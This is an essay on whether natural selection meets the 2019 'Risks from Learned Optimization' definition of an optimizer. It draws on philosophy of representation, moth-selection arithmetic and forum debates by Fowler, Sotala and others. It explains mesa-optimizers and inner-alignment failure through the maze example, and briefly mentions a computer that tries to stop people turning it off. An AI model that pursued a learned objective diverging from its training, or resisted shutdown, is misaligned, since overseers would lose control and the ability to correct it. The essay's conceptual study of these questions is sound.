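# Does natural selection count as an optimizer if nothing in it represents its objective?

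## The definition of an optimizer and the two processes it is applied to

Optimization is the search for whatever does best by some standard: the shortest route, the cheapest design, or the neural network that makes the fewest mistakes. Mathematicians and programmers usually write the standard as an objective function, a rule that gives each candidate a score. AI safety researchers use the word *optimizer* more narrowly. They want to know which systems themselves optimize, because a system that searches competently for the wrong thing could do a lot of damage.

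Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give an influential definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A few pages later, they also describe biological evolution as an optimizer, the one that produced human brains. These claims are hard to reconcile, because natural selection tries out variants and keeps some of them, but no gene, organism or habitat seems to represent an objective for scoring them.

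### What the definition requires

The definition grows out of a distinction between a system's "purpose" and its "goal", which are easy to confuse. The paper uses "purpose" for the job that a person or process has optimized the system to do, and "goal" for whatever the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, and the definition of an optimizer is meant to determine whether a given system also has a goal.

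The definition has four requirements. There must be a system with a boundary, so that what happens inside it can be distinguished from what happens around it. There must be a space of candidates, which may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". The system must search that space, evaluating candidates and looking for ones that score highly. Finally, the objective function that scores them must be explicitly represented within the system.

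A car's route planner meets all four. It generates routes, computes a travel time for each and shows the driver the quickest. The rule for computing travel time is code that a programmer could find and alter. Hubinger and colleagues give two examples of optimizers, planning algorithms and machine learning algorithms. The latter search through possible settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that fix what the network computes) and improve them with respect to some objective.

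Natural selection has trouble mainly with the last requirement, which is worded differently in two parts of the paper. The objective must be "explicitly represented within the system" in the main text, but only "internally-represented" in the glossary. From here on, an explicitly represented objective is one stored in an identifiable part of a system, which the system consults when it evaluates candidates.

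### Bottle caps and the appeal to internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, "what algorithm it is physically implementing", rather than by its input-output behaviour. They give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search and therefore does not optimize for anything. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. Similarly, they say that training optimizes an image-classifying neural network for low error, but the network generally does no optimizing itself.

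Filan had used the bottle cap example earlier, in the August 2018 blog post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, where he credits it to Abram Demski. He used it to argue against definitions that go by results alone. On such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity comes out much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The cap then counts as an optimizer, and Filan's liver counts as an optimizer of his bank balance, since a person without a working liver earns nothing. Filan wanted a definition that could be checked from an algorithm's source code without running it, and in a later review of the post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced one. In the post, he calls evolution, the process that made the liver, "sort of an optimisation process".

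Hubinger defended the structural approach in a February 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. A programmer might train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for reaching the exit. A model that learned to head for the exit would behave the same during training as one that learned to head for the arrow. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the first would go to the exit and the second to the arrow. Similarly, a model that searches by an objective and a model that follows rules of thumb can behave the same throughout training and differently afterward. Anyone who wants to predict which kind of model training will produce therefore has to consider their internal structure, for instance which kind is simpler.

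Defining an optimizer by its structure makes it harder to show that natural selection is one. The case has to rest on how the process works, whereas under a definition based on results, eyes and wings would be enough.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The paper's main concern is a learning algorithm that searches for a good model and finds one that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer*, and they call the model a *mesa-optimizer* if it runs a search of its own. They coined the term from *mesa*, which they give as Greek for "below", as the opposite of *meta*. The base optimizer chooses among possible models according to the *base objective*, and the mesa-optimizer chooses among possible outputs according to the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened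 to produce good performance in training.

*Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The model that heads for the green arrow is a failure of inner alignment, because it was rewarded for reaching the exit but learned a different objective. If the programmers had wanted the maze solved without broken walls but rewarded only reaching the exit, the failure would have been one of outer alignment.

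On the assumption that a mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights, Hubinger and colleagues put the relation between the two objectives into a pair of equations:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy (a rule that leads from situations to actions), and E for the expected value. The left-hand equation describes the base optimizer, which picks the parameters whose policy does best by O_base. The right-hand equation describes the mesa-optimizer, which follows the policy that does best by O_mesa. O_mesa affects the base optimizer's choice only through the behaviour it produces, so training can leave a wrong mesa-objective in place as long as the behaviour is right.

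The paper distinguishes both from a *behavioral objective*, the objective a system appears to pursue, judging only by its behavior. Even a brick has a trivial behavioral objective, to do exactly what a brick does, which is presumably why the definition requires an objective represented inside the system.

Yet the paper requires much less of the base objective, which it describes as "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using to select between different possible systems", without mentioning representation. Here, a criterion is whatever in fact decides which candidates stay and which go, whether or not anything represents it. Hubinger and colleagues allow O_base to be the negative of the loss, the future discounted reward, or "simply some fitness function". On this wording, natural selection could have a base objective even if nothing in nature represented it.

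Hubinger and colleagues' glossary defines a base optimizer as "an optimizer that searches through algorithms according to some objective", so a base optimizer must meet the full definition of an optimizer, including having an internally represented objective. Taken literally, the entries imply that evolution either has such an objective or is not a base optimizer. However, Hubinger and colleagues wrote in the same paper that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that the lack of a formal specification of optimization made it harder to check whether a given model performs optimization.

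### What the paper says about evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the gap between base and mesa-objectives outside machine learning. They write that, "to a first approximation", evolution selects among organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness in a given environment, which serves as its objective function. Fitness is a variant's expected reproductive success, and inclusive genetic fitness adds the variant's effects on relatives that carry the same genes.

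On this account, most organisms are not trying to achieve anything. A plant, for example, carries out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans and some other animals have brains that run goal-directed searches, which let them do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. But the objective in a human brain is not the objective of evolution. People seldom care how common their alleles (their versions of particular genes) are in the population, and some decide to have no children. On this view, one can think of evolution as a base optimizer that produced brains, which are mesa-optimizers whose behaviour need not be aligned with evolution.

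In a footnote, the authors concede that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and promise more careful arguments later.

An analogy can help a reader grasp an idea even if it breaks down in many places, but an existence proof has to be a real instance. Human evolution can show that a base optimizer *can* produce a mesa-optimizer with a different objective only if evolution is itself a base optimizer, or close enough to one that the difference doesn't undermine the proof.

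Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution in their more careful arguments. They compare deep learning, where the base optimizer sets each parameter directly, with biology, where it "selects DNA strings" that build a brain only indirectly. They also use evolution to explain why a mesa-optimizer might pursue stand-ins for the base objective. A brain can easily aim at food and company, but a child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. They class genetic algorithms, which are programs modelled on natural selection, as a form of local search, along with gradient descent.

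Other writers use the example without the footnote. Rice, Bensinger and Bloom use natural selection and humans as their illustration in *Mesa-Optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), and say without qualification that natural selection "optimizes for reproductive fitness". *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay that criticizes one use of the comparison, says the comparison is common among people who think about the safety of artificial general intelligence and calls the 2019 paper perhaps its most explicit discussion.

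### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how many descendants they leave. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) broke it into three principles, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential reproduction). The population will change as long as all three principles hold.

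The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

Lewontin also describes a case with no organisms. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added RNA to serve as the first template. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions a mutant copied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. Without a chemical that inhibits copying, the original RNA and a resistant mutant both doubled every minute. With the inhibitor, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. If the two start in equal numbers and keep doubling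 at these slower rates, the mutant outnumbers the original by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. The RNA molecules therefore show variation, inheritance and differential reproduction.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a random sample of data. The loss is the value of the loss function, an objective function that programmers write in code and in which lower is better.

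### Three answers

People who notice the mismatch can respond in three ways. One is to apply the definition as it stands and conclude that natural selection is not an optimizer. Stephen Fowler does this in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, arguing in part that our environment contains no single explicit representation of fitness.

Another option is to keep the definition but change what counts as the system. On this view, the population and its surroundings search together, and the objective is somewhere in the surroundings. Fowler considers versions in which the system is the environment or all the matter on the earth's surface, but does not accept them.

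The remaining answer is that natural selection is an optimizer and the definition is too strict in requiring an explicit representation of the objective. A commenter argued this in a reply to Fowler's post, and by the end of the exchange Fowler was "fairly confident" that this part of the definition needs changing.

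## The case that natural selection fails the definition

Whether natural selection fails the 2019 definition depends on what it takes for a system to represent an objective explicitly. Philosophers of mind have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using chess programs and pocket calculators as examples, to work out how much of what a mind or a computer can do has to be written down inside it. Their accounts disagree, but none gives much support to the claim that natural selection explicitly represents an objective.

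### What "explicitly represented" could mean

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three kinds of representation in "Styles of Mental Representation" (early 1980s). *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains all three. An *explicit* representation is a physical object with a meaning, which a system stores and can interpret and use. An *implicit* representation is anything that follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up. A *tacit* representation is part of the machinery. A pocket calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic. A calculator that used a stored table of sums would give the same answers, but it would represent the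 sums explicitly.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from Dennett's story about a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that it thought it should get its queen out early, although this was not stated explicitly anywhere in the program. Cummins describes several places where such information could be, including the order in which a program does things. If a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, then reaching the capacitors carries the information that the power supply works, and no entry in memory needs to record this. Cummins calls this *control-implicit* information.

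*Domain-implicit* information depends on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" will take a visitor to Cummins's house without stating where it is. To work out the location, someone would have to follow them, either through the streets or on a sufficiently detailed map.

Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A chess program represents the positions of the pieces, since it records them and reasons from them. It may also contain an instruction to bring the queen out early, which it only executes. In Cummins's view, the program represents that instruction only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled then stretch".

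Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, shifts attention from where information is to how quickly a system can use it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists Kirsh's four conditions for explicitness. Symbols must be easy to separate from one another. Identifying each symbol and its meaning must be trivial. The system must be able to read a symbol in constant time, which means a time that does not grow with the size of the task. What a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. Explicitness then comes in degrees. The numeral "5" gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, because a reader of the longer expression still has to calculate.

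Steiner objects that speed of access shows what a system can do but shows little about how it stores the information. He also rejects an older view, which he attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, that explicit information needs a symbol with its own internal structure, rather like a sentence on a page. Brains do not seem to store much in that form. His own definition requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content in the system at the time.

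Even Fodor and Pylyshyn did not require a system to represent every rule it follows. If a system had to consult a further rule before applying any rule, it could never apply one, so some rules must be built in. The 2019 definition is consistent with this, because it requires an explicit representation of the objective but leaves open how the system represents the procedure that uses it.

### Looking for fitness in a genome, a population and a habitat

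The genome is the most promising place to look for a representation of the objective, because it is the part of living nature most like a stored text. A cell copies a gene and reads the copy three letters at a time, and nearly every group of three specifies one building block of a protein. The groups are separate, the cell's machinery identifies them reliably, and reading one takes about the same time whatever the gene's length. The genome therefore represents how to build proteins quite explicitly by Kirsh's conditions.

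A genome can specify proteins without specifying fitness, as the peppered moth shows. Light moths were once the most common in England because birds had trouble seeing them. When factories blackened the surroundings, dark moths were better hidden and became more common, and the light ones returned once pollution fell. An allele for dark wings has the same DNA sequence in a clean wood as in a sooty one, but its fitness is low in the first and high in the second, so that fitness is neither explicit nor implied in the genome. At most it is domain-implicit, like the location of Cummins's house. Someone who had only the DNA would have to put the moths in a wood, or in a very good simulation of one, to find out how they would do.

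A genome also carries traces of past selection, since all its alleles come from ancestors that bred. A moth laying eggs must have escaped the birds so far, much as a program checking capacitors must have found that the power supply works. The egg-laying carries control-implicit information about survival, but the moth has no record of that information to compare with the records of other moths.

The most obvious candidate for a representation of fitness in a population is the frequency of each allele. Suppose two types of organism start with ten individuals each, and individuals of one type leave an average of three offspring while those of the other leave four. After seven generations, the faster-growing type makes up almost 90 per cent of the population. A biologist could calculate the relative fitness of the two types from their frequencies in successive generations, so the frequencies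 carry information about fitness.

On the account that Spitzer takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a thing represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire reliably causes it, but smoke does not represent fire because it lacks that function. Allele frequencies are like smoke in this respect. They change because some variants leave more descendants, and also by chance, but nothing in the population uses them as a measure of success. They do affect the next generation, since a common allele has more copies to pass on. But a common allele may be declining and a rare one spreading, so the frequencies act as a stock of variants to select from and are a poor guide to which variants are doing well.

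The habitat contains many of the things that determine which moths breed, such as soot, birds and frost. Frost represents nothing. A bird that hunts by sight presumably represents something, perhaps a shape on the bark that looks edible, but it doesn't need to estimate how many grandchildren the moth would have had. Fitness depends on all these causes together, and on the moths' own fertility. By Kirsh's measure, information about fitness is about as far from explicit as information can be, because the only general way to extract it is to let the moths live out their lives.

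Someone might argue that natural selection represents its objective tacitly. Moths and birds interact so that well-hidden moths spread, just as a calculator's circuits interact so that the sums come out right. This would not satisfy a definition that requires *explicit* representation, and it is doubtful that it counts even as tacit representation. Spitzer requires tacit representations to have the function of carrying their information. The calculator's circuits have that function because engineers gave it to them. She argues that the body of a female cricket, which steers her toward a male's song, has a similar function because natural selection favoured it. Natural selection itself had no engineer, and no earlier round of selection picked it from among rival processes. It is more like Cummins's rubber band, since variants that leave more descendants become more common whether or not anything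 represents that rule.

Cummins's distinction also creates a difficulty for people who use it against natural selection. He points out that the text of a chess program may be stored on a disk, but the software that runs the program reads that text, and the chess program only executes it. The same is true of a loss function written in code. If executing a rule doesn't amount to representing it, then a training program doesn't obviously represent its loss function either. The best answer is probably that a training program usually does more than execute the rule. It computes a number for how badly the network did on each batch of data and holds that number in memory, whereas nothing in a wood computes a number for how well a moth did.

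### The missing system and the missing representation

Stephen Fowler first asks what the system is. He takes evolution, at least on the small scale, to be the change in allele frequencies over generations. A change is not an object with an inside, so it is hard to see how an objective could be represented "within" it. A bottle cap, by contrast, is plainly separate from its designer. Anyone who says that in evolution the system optimizes itself has to name that system, and none of the candidates Fowler tries is something people would ordinarily call evolution.

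Fowler calls this his weak argument, and that seems right. Gradient descent is also a process, and nobody can point to it separately from the computer that runs it. But that computer has a program and a memory, and anyone can check whether the loss function is in there. With natural selection, someone has to draw the system's boundary before anyone can check whether the objective is inside it. The argument does not prove that no suitable boundary exists, but it justifies asking anyone who says that the objective is inside the system which system they mean.

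He puts more weight on the missing representation. Someone who trains a model can write the loss function down and build a physical device that computes it. The word "single" makes his claim that the environment contains no single explicit representation of fitness harder to refute than it might look. Nature contains plenty of partial evaluations, as when a bird goes for the moth it can see best or a female animal prefers one male over another. Some of these may well involve explicit representations in a brain. But each concerns only one influence on reproduction, and no part of the environment combines them into an overall score. (Fowler's other main argument is that evolution can go round in cycles, which bears on whether it has one definite criterion.)

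Fowler accepts that his argument also applies when people train a model by rating its answers. The standard they apply is in their heads, outside the training program, so on his view this kind of machine learning has no internal representation of its objective either. That is awkward for a definition meant to cover machine learning, but less so in practice, because developers often train a second network to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the score. This second network is a stored scoring rule, even if it is harder to read than a line of code.

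### Editing the rules of checkmate

A commenter on Fowler's post asked about AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the best way to play keeps changing, yet its training is obviously optimization. Fowler agreed and said the example had made him much less confident in his argument. He could think of only one remaining difference, which is that the program contains a definition of checkmate, written as conditions on the state of the board, that a programmer can find and alter by changing certain bits. To do the equivalent with evolution, someone would have to change the environment itself, which contains no explicit representation to edit.

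This is a good practical test of explicitness, perhaps a better one than Fowler thought. Suppose a programmer changes AlphaZero's rules so that a player wins by getting its king to the far side of the board. Training will now produce a different kind of player, even if the pieces, the network and the learning procedure stay the same. If the programmer instead swapped winning and losing, training would produce a program that plays to get checkmated.

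Natural selection has no comparable place to make the edit. Altering a moth's genome or removing all the dark moths from the population changes the candidates but not the criterion. Cleaning the soot off the trees does change which moths do well, but it does so by changing the trees, which may also affect the insects and plants that live on them. No change to the wood could make selection favour moths that leave *fewer* descendants, because in any wood the variant that selection favours is the one that spreads by leaving more. Fowler similarly says that evolution is stuck with genes that are good at getting passed on.

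The bits in a computer are part of the world, so editing the rules of checkmate also changes the world. But the bits affect the game only because the program reads them as conditions for winning, whereas soot on a tree hides a dark moth without anything having to read it.

The test is harder to apply to a chess machine with the rules of checkmate in its wiring. An engineer could still change the rules, but would have to rebuild part of the machine, as with Dennett's calculator. There is probably a continuum between editing a line of code and rewiring a machine, so the test will not always give a clear answer. Natural selection is not near the middle of that continuum, however, because nothing in the wood has the job of detecting fitness in the way that a circuit in the wired machine has the job of detecting checkmate.

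### Breeding moths for lightness

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI safety, has a different objection to the claim that evolution optimizes for fitness. He argues that selection is for particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours them. He skimmed two textbooks on evolution and, as far as he could tell, neither described it as a process that optimizes for genetic fitness. Both warned against thinking of evolution as an agent.

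His main example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. For simplicity, a single gene controls their colour, and it has two versions, or alleles, one light and one dark. Each moth has two copies of the gene. Of the breeder's 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark alleles. The light allele therefore accounts for 120 of the 200 copies (36 × 2 + 48), a frequency of 0.60.

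The breeder chooses moths by eye. All of the moths with two light alleles look light enough to breed, as do three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark alleles (perhaps because other genes or the environment also affect their colour). If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation is as follows.

| Moth's alleles | Moths | Allowed to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
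|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele now accounts for 5,400 of 8,000 copies, so its frequency has risen from 0.60 to 0.675. Sotala then works out the fitness of each allele as the number of copies passed on for every copy at the start. For the light allele this is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and for the dark allele it is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The average over all 200 copies is 40. The new frequency of an allele is its old frequency multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness:

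0.60 × 45 / 40 = 0.675

The population's average fitness also rises as the light allele spreads. If the moths in the new generation pair at random and the breeder keeps choosing the same way, about 84 in every 100 will breed, compared with 80 the first time.

Yet it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitness figures measure how much the breeder's choices favoured the light allele. Sotala notes that saying whatever gets selected has the highest fitness is close to a tautology. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness.

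Birds could replace the breeder in this example. If they eat none of the moths with two light alleles, a quarter of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark alleles, and the survivors breed as before, every number in the table stays the same. Sotala concludes that fitness is no more the target here than it was for the breeder, and that it is more informative to say that selection optimized the moths for a colour that suits their environment.

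### No objective, or the wrong name for it

Taken at face value, Sotala's conclusion is only that "fitness" is the wrong name. He still describes evolution as optimizing for something, namely whichever traits it currently favours. (He goes on to draw a conclusion about how well AI systems will keep the goals they were trained for, which is a separate matter.)

A commenter on his essay doubted even that much, pointing out that traits do not come into favour at random. Light moths spread when being light helps them survive and reproduce, and dark moths spread when being dark does. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to the real target than a colour preference that keeps reversing. The commenter also thought that the order of causation differs between the breeder and the birds. The breeder first chooses a colour and then makes it the fitter one, whereas in the wild the environment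 determines which colour is favoured.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fitness". Sotala's figures of 45 and 32.5 are tallies of copies passed on, and it is trivial that the allele with the higher tally becomes more common. If fitness is *expected* reproductive success, the claim that fitter alleles become more common is no longer trivial, because an allele with better prospects can still die out through bad luck. Similarly, a well-hidden moth has better prospects than a conspicuous one even if a storm happens to kill it. Expected fitness is a more serious candidate for what selection favours, but it is harder to find in nature because it is an average over everything that might happen to the moths, including things that never do.

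The comparison between the breeder and the birds supports Fowler's argument more than Sotala's. The breeder has an objective that can be stated without looking at which moths bred, so the breeder can make mistakes. A breeder who wanted only moths with two light alleles would have let 44 of the wrong ones breed, because 36 mixed moths and 8 with two dark alleles looked light enough. When the birds do the choosing, the same 44 moths breed. A bird can misjudge whether something is edible, but it hasn't made a mistake about which moths should breed, because there was no standard for the moths to meet.

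The equations of selection cannot settle whether natural selection has an objective, because they describe the moth population equally well whether the selecting is done by a breeder who has an objective or by birds that have none for the colour of future moths. The fact that the equations fit is therefore no evidence that anything represents fitness as a goal. Calling the target "dark colour" or "good camouflage" instead of fitness does not help natural selection meet the definition, because nothing in the wood represents those as standards for moths to meet either.

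## The case that natural selection passes once the environment is counted as part of the system

One way to find an objective within natural selection is to count everything that takes part as one system: the moths, the trees they rest on, the birds that eat them and the frosts that kill some of them. The optimizer is then the population together with its environment. This answers Fowler's objection that evolution is not a separate system, because a wood and its moths make up a physical object, even if few people would call that object evolution.

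The writers who come closest to this argument each supply only part of it, so what follows is a rough reconstruction. The candidates are heritable variants, such as light and dark wings. The wood tests each variant physically. Moths that carry it hatch, birds eat some, frost kills others, and the rest breed. The number of offspring they leave is the variant's score, and variants with high scores make up more of the next generation. Everything that affects the scores, from the soot to the birds' eyesight, is part of the system, so the criterion is inside the system too. The last step is that a criterion inside the system that does the scoring counts as explicitly represented there. The earlier steps are fairly safe, but the last one needs a lot of support.

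### Writers who hold parts of the view

The claim that natural selection searches comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), he describes optimization as hitting small targets in a large search space. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms would almost certainly not produce a vehicle, so a process that reliably produces cars must be doing a great deal of selecting. Yudkowsky counts both intelligence and natural selection as such processes, with targets "defined by implicit preferences". For natural selection, the implicit preference is for more efficient replicators. He calls this description an approximation, and because he describes the preferences as implicit, he offers no support for the argument's last step.

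Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) presents natural selection as an algorithm, a series of mindless steps that can run in any material, and compares it to a knockout tournament. If 1,024 people toss coins in pairs and the losers drop out, after ten rounds one person will have won ten times in a row but will be no more likely than anyone else to win the next toss. The winner of a tennis tournament, however, would probably beat most of the field again. Neither tournament needs a written description of a good player, because the matches test the players, but only the tennis matches test something a player could carry into another match. A storm that kills moths at random is like the coin tosses, and birds that overlook dark moths on sooty bark are more like the tennis. As Dennett points out, bumpy courts would add luck to the tennis without removing the advantage of skill.

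*Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), by Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, describes evolution as a process that "searches through configurations of matter" for good replicators, and gives it and SGD as examples of base optimizers. Mikulik refers to the objective of the selection pressure but does not say where it is. Discussing trained models in the AXRP interview, Hubinger said that once a model selects from a large space by some criterion, the criterion has become "an objective of sorts". If that also applied to a wood, natural selection would have an objective simply because it selects. When evolution came up, however, Hubinger called it a training process and warned that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about the example.

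Filan also asked Hubinger about a maze program with misleading names. Its "utility" was the length of a path, and its "maximizer" looked for the minimum. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective was to find the shortest path. This helps the environment view a little, because it suggests that an objective depends on how the search operates, whatever its parts are called. However, the maze program contains a rule for measuring paths, which it applies to one path after another, and a wood contains no such rule.

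### Finding the heaviest of ten stones

Suppose someone wants the heaviest of ten stones and has a balance with two pans. They put a stone in each pan, keep the one that sinks, and put the next stone in the empty pan. After nine comparisons, they are left with the heaviest. They could also weigh each stone on a scale, enter the weights in a table, and have a program go down the table keeping the largest figure so far, which also takes nine comparisons. Both methods select by weight, but only the program represents it, since the person using the balance never learns what any stone weighs.

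This is a simplified version of an example from John Wentworth's *search in territory vs search in map* (2021). Wentworth argues that the same algorithm can run on things in the world or on a model of them. The model takes more work to make, but people can reuse it. With the table, a program can also find the lightest stone, or three stones that together weigh five kilograms, without anyone touching the stones again. But the table can be wrong in ways that the balance can't. If someone chips a large piece off the heaviest stone after the weighing, the program will still choose that stone as the heaviest.

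Although a wood contains nothing like the table of weights, natural selection resembles the balance. It acts on the actual consequences of having dark wings, including any that a biologist would leave out of a model. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes death and reproductive fitness as a slow "ground-truth" loss that constrains faster and possibly misguided ways of learning.

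The table makes the objective explicit because it stores a score for each stone, which the program reads. The balance produces the result of each comparison but does not store it after someone lifts the stones off.

Some readers of Wentworth's essay doubted the distinction. One argued that the information is present in both cases, whether in a separate table or in the stones themselves. This is probably the best defence of the argument's last step, since it would let the wood represent fitness just by containing the things that determine it. But a stone has a weight without recording it. If having a property were enough to represent it explicitly, everything would explicitly represent all its own properties, and the requirement would rule nothing out.

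Another reader thought the difference was one of degree, and there are cases in between. Someone could use the balance to arrange the stones on a shelf from lightest to heaviest. A later user could then read each stone's rank from its place, so the shelf would work as a crude table. Nothing in a wood ranks the moths in advance, so there is no ranking to consult later.

### Sieves and rivers

If physical sorting counts as evaluation, a sieve passes too. When someone shakes gravel in a sieve with one-centimetre holes, the pebbles small enough to fit fall through and the rest stay behind. The criterion is the size of the holes, which are part of the system of sieve and gravel. It is easier to find than the criterion in a wood, because anyone can measure the holes or fit a mesh with larger ones.

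A river sorts pebbles by size without a sieve. Fast water carries stones that slow water drops, so the largest settle first where the current weakens. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins lists rivers among the "simple" things that don't tempt anyone to suspect a designer. He also describes a beach where waves have sorted the pebbles into bands by size, with no mind planning it.

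Some writers would accept these cases. Wentworth gives water flowing downhill as an example of optimization, alongside thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. Dennett calls surf sorting sand grains an algorithmic process, and guesses that one could treat anything as an algorithm. This does not trouble him, because people will only bother to do so when it explains something, such as why the grains on a beach are so uniform.

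That is reasonable for explaining beaches, but less useful in a definition meant to pick out systems that might competently pursue the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to exclude bottle caps, which are much like sieves without holes. If natural selection qualifies only in a sense that also covers rivers, we learn very little about it from the environment view.

### Where the boundary goes

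The view has a further problem if people may draw the system's boundary wherever they like. A bottle cap and its designer together contain an objective, because the designer has one. An image classifier and the computer that trained it together contain a loss function, even if the classifier itself does no searching. With a wide enough boundary, the requirement that the objective be "within the system" excludes nothing. The 2019 definition is meant to help us ask whether a trained network has an objective of its own, and that question would become pointless.

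In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint deliberately draws the boundary widely, considering "the whole system jointly" rather than separating an engine from the thing being optimized. His definition requires only that part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. He can draw the boundary this widely because his definition doesn't require a represented objective, whereas doing so under the 2019 definition would make that requirement trivial.

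They could reply that a boundary can be blurred without being arbitrary. Joar Skalse, another author of the 2019 paper, makes a related point in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). He considers the objection that no sharp line separates the inside of a computer from the outside, and answers that a computer that only solves equations of a certain kind still differs from one that also tries to stop people turning it off.

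A defender of the environment view could adopt a rule that none of these writers states: the system includes anything that would change which candidates win if it were different. Birds and soot are then part of the system, because other birds or cleaner bark would favour other moths, but a quarry in another country is not. The rule also separates a trained classifier from its loss function. Changing the loss function after training would not affect what the classifier does because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a learned algorithm's output no longer depends on the base objective once training is over.

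This rule deals with the worry that the boundary could go anywhere by counting whatever determines which candidates remain as part of the system. The drawback is that every process that selects anything, including the river, then has its criterion inside it.

A narrower boundary does not help either. Yudkowsky distinguishes the structure of optimization, such as mutation, recombination and selection, from its products, such as cats, which hardly ever change that structure. (Sex, cells and DNA are rare exceptions.) Someone could count only the machinery of mutation, recombination and reproduction as the system, but that would leave out the birds and the soot, along with most of what decides which moths do well. Natural selection's criterion is inside the system only if the boundary is wide, and with a wide boundary the same is true of anything that selects. So the case depends on whether the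 criterion is explicitly represented, which moving the boundary does not settle.

### Survivors as the source of new variants

The best reply to the sieve is that natural selection is cumulative. Dawkins says that simple sieving could not produce anything like the order in a living thing, because it sorts pebbles once and for all. In cumulative selection, the survivors of one round produce the variants in the next. Sieved gravel does not produce new gravel, so putting it through the same sieve again achieves almost nothing.

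Starting each attempt from the best design so far can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a design has 20 features, each with two possible forms, only one of which is any good. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs. A process that makes complete designs at random and tests each one will need about a million attempts on average to find the best. Now suppose the process starts with ten features wrong, changes one feature at random each time, and keeps the change only if the design improves. It will need about 59 attempts on average (20/10 + 20/9 + ... + 20/1), even though its tests are no more informative than before.

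The example assumes that each feature helps by itself, but many do not. In *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, Sterelny points out that a horn on a horse's head might look like a useful weapon but would do harm unless the skull and neck also changed to bear the weight. He therefore says that adaptive change depends on accumulating small differences. Dawkins pictures the possibilities as a space in which neighbours are one mutation apart. As a review in the London Review of Books explains, this lets selection travel a long way through the space by single steps, whereas a bucket of gravel has no such space to travel through.

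Natural selection searches the space of DNA sequences because earlier results affect which candidates come next. Wentworth objects that evolution does not "actually search" this space, because it samples only a relatively small part of it. But no process could try every setting of a large neural network's parameters either, and Hubinger and colleagues still say that learning algorithms search through them.

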